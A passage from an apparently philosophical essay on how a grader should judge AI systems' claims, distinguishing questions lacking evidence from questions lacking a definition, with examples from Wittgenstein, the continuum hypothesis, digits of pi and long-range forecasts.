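Pérez-Escobar and Sarikaya acknowledge that in a new situation there may be no standard to apply. Their example is whether a chess player who accidentally knocks over some pieces should lose the time spent putting them back. Under the international rules of chess, the player does, but somebody had to decide that, and studying the older rules more carefully might not have revealed the answer.

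### A missing fact or a missing definition

In §157 of *Philosophical Investigations*, a teacher trains pupils to read aloud. One pupil gets an occasional word right by accident, and after a while gets nearly all of them right. Wittgenstein says that it makes no sense to ask which word the pupil really read first unless somebody defines it, for example as the first word in the first run of 50 correct ones. Anyone with a complete recording of the lessons could then find the word, but the recording would not help without a definition.

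The question about the oak has the opposite problem. Everyone knows what would make an answer right, but the evidence no longer exists, and no definition can recover it.

A grader can tell these cases apart by imagining that they have every relevant fact. If the facts would settle the matter, the grader should note "true or false, but I cannot tell which". If two people with all the facts could still give opposite verdicts without either making a mistake, the question has no settled meaning. The physics question that left out its convention for spins had this problem, because no measurement could have shown which of the two energies was correct.

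In *Alone Together*, Beran (2026) describes asking ChatGPT for songs that express "melancholic euphoria", Beran's own phrase. ChatGPT suggested Radiohead's "Karma Police", which seemed to Beran to miss the point. But Beran isn't sure the phrase can be defined, and another listener might think the song is a perfect example. A grader could record whether Beran liked the suggestion, but not whether it was correct.

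The continuum hypothesis states that no infinite collection is larger than the collection of whole numbers but smaller than the collection of all points on a line. Kurt Gödel and Paul Cohen proved that the standard axioms of mathematics can neither prove nor refute it, assuming those axioms are consistent. Gödel believed that the hypothesis was still either true or false and that better axioms might show which, while others think the idea of an infinite collection isn't definite enough to settle it. A grader can reject an AI system's claim to have proved the hypothesis from the standard axioms without resolving this disagreement.

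### Three AI claims

Wittgenstein asked whether 7777 occurs in the decimal expansion of π before anyone had calculated enough digits to know. The ENIAC computer reached the sequence in 1949, starting at the 1,589th decimal place, but the method for calculating the digits had already fixed the answer. A theorem whose proof nobody has read is in the same position if its terms are clearly defined, because the rules of proof determine what would count as a mistake. If reliable checkers accept the proof, the grader can mark the theorem true. If the proof is too large for any computer, the grader can't tell. Kripke's sceptic gives no special reason to distrust long proofs, because the objection that nobody's past use of the rules covers line 17 million applies equally to 68 + 57.

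A forecast about human society 10,000 years from now is hard to grade because nobody knows enough about how societies change, not because of the distance in time. Astronomers can already confirm that Vega will be the bright star nearest the sky's north pole in about 12,000 years, because they understand how the Earth's axis moves. But if an AI system predicts that fewer than a billion people will be alive in the year 12026, a grader today can only write "cannot tell". Some philosophers think that statements about people's future choices aren't yet true or false, but the grader would write the same thing either way.

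Such a forecast can also become ambiguous. If some of our descendants are copies of human minds running on computers, a census-taker in 12026 could count every human and every copy and still not know whether the forecast had come true. The forecaster could reduce this risk by saying now whether such copies count as people. But nobody can anticipate every case. Graunt's contemporaries, for example, could not have said whether a patient whose heart beats but whose brain has stopped working belongs on the list of deaths.

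No human uses the word "gloobish", so how a grader should treat "this house is gloobish" depends on what else people can observe. If residents of gloobish houses die young, people can mark the red light's predictions right or wrong, just as they could check the diarist's "S" against a gauge. They can do this even if, as Quine might have said, they could translate "gloobish" in several ways. If two AI systems use the word to coordinate on a task, people may be able to work out which uses succeed.

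If an AI system's claim uses a word that isn't connected to anything people can detect, a grader should not mark the claim true or false, because the system might be right by a standard of its own. The same applies if the system says an act is wrong in a sense no human has ever had in mind. People could begin to assess that claim if the system connected the new sense to something they already recognise, such as cruelty or a broken promise, though they would still disagree about many cases, as they do about cruelty.
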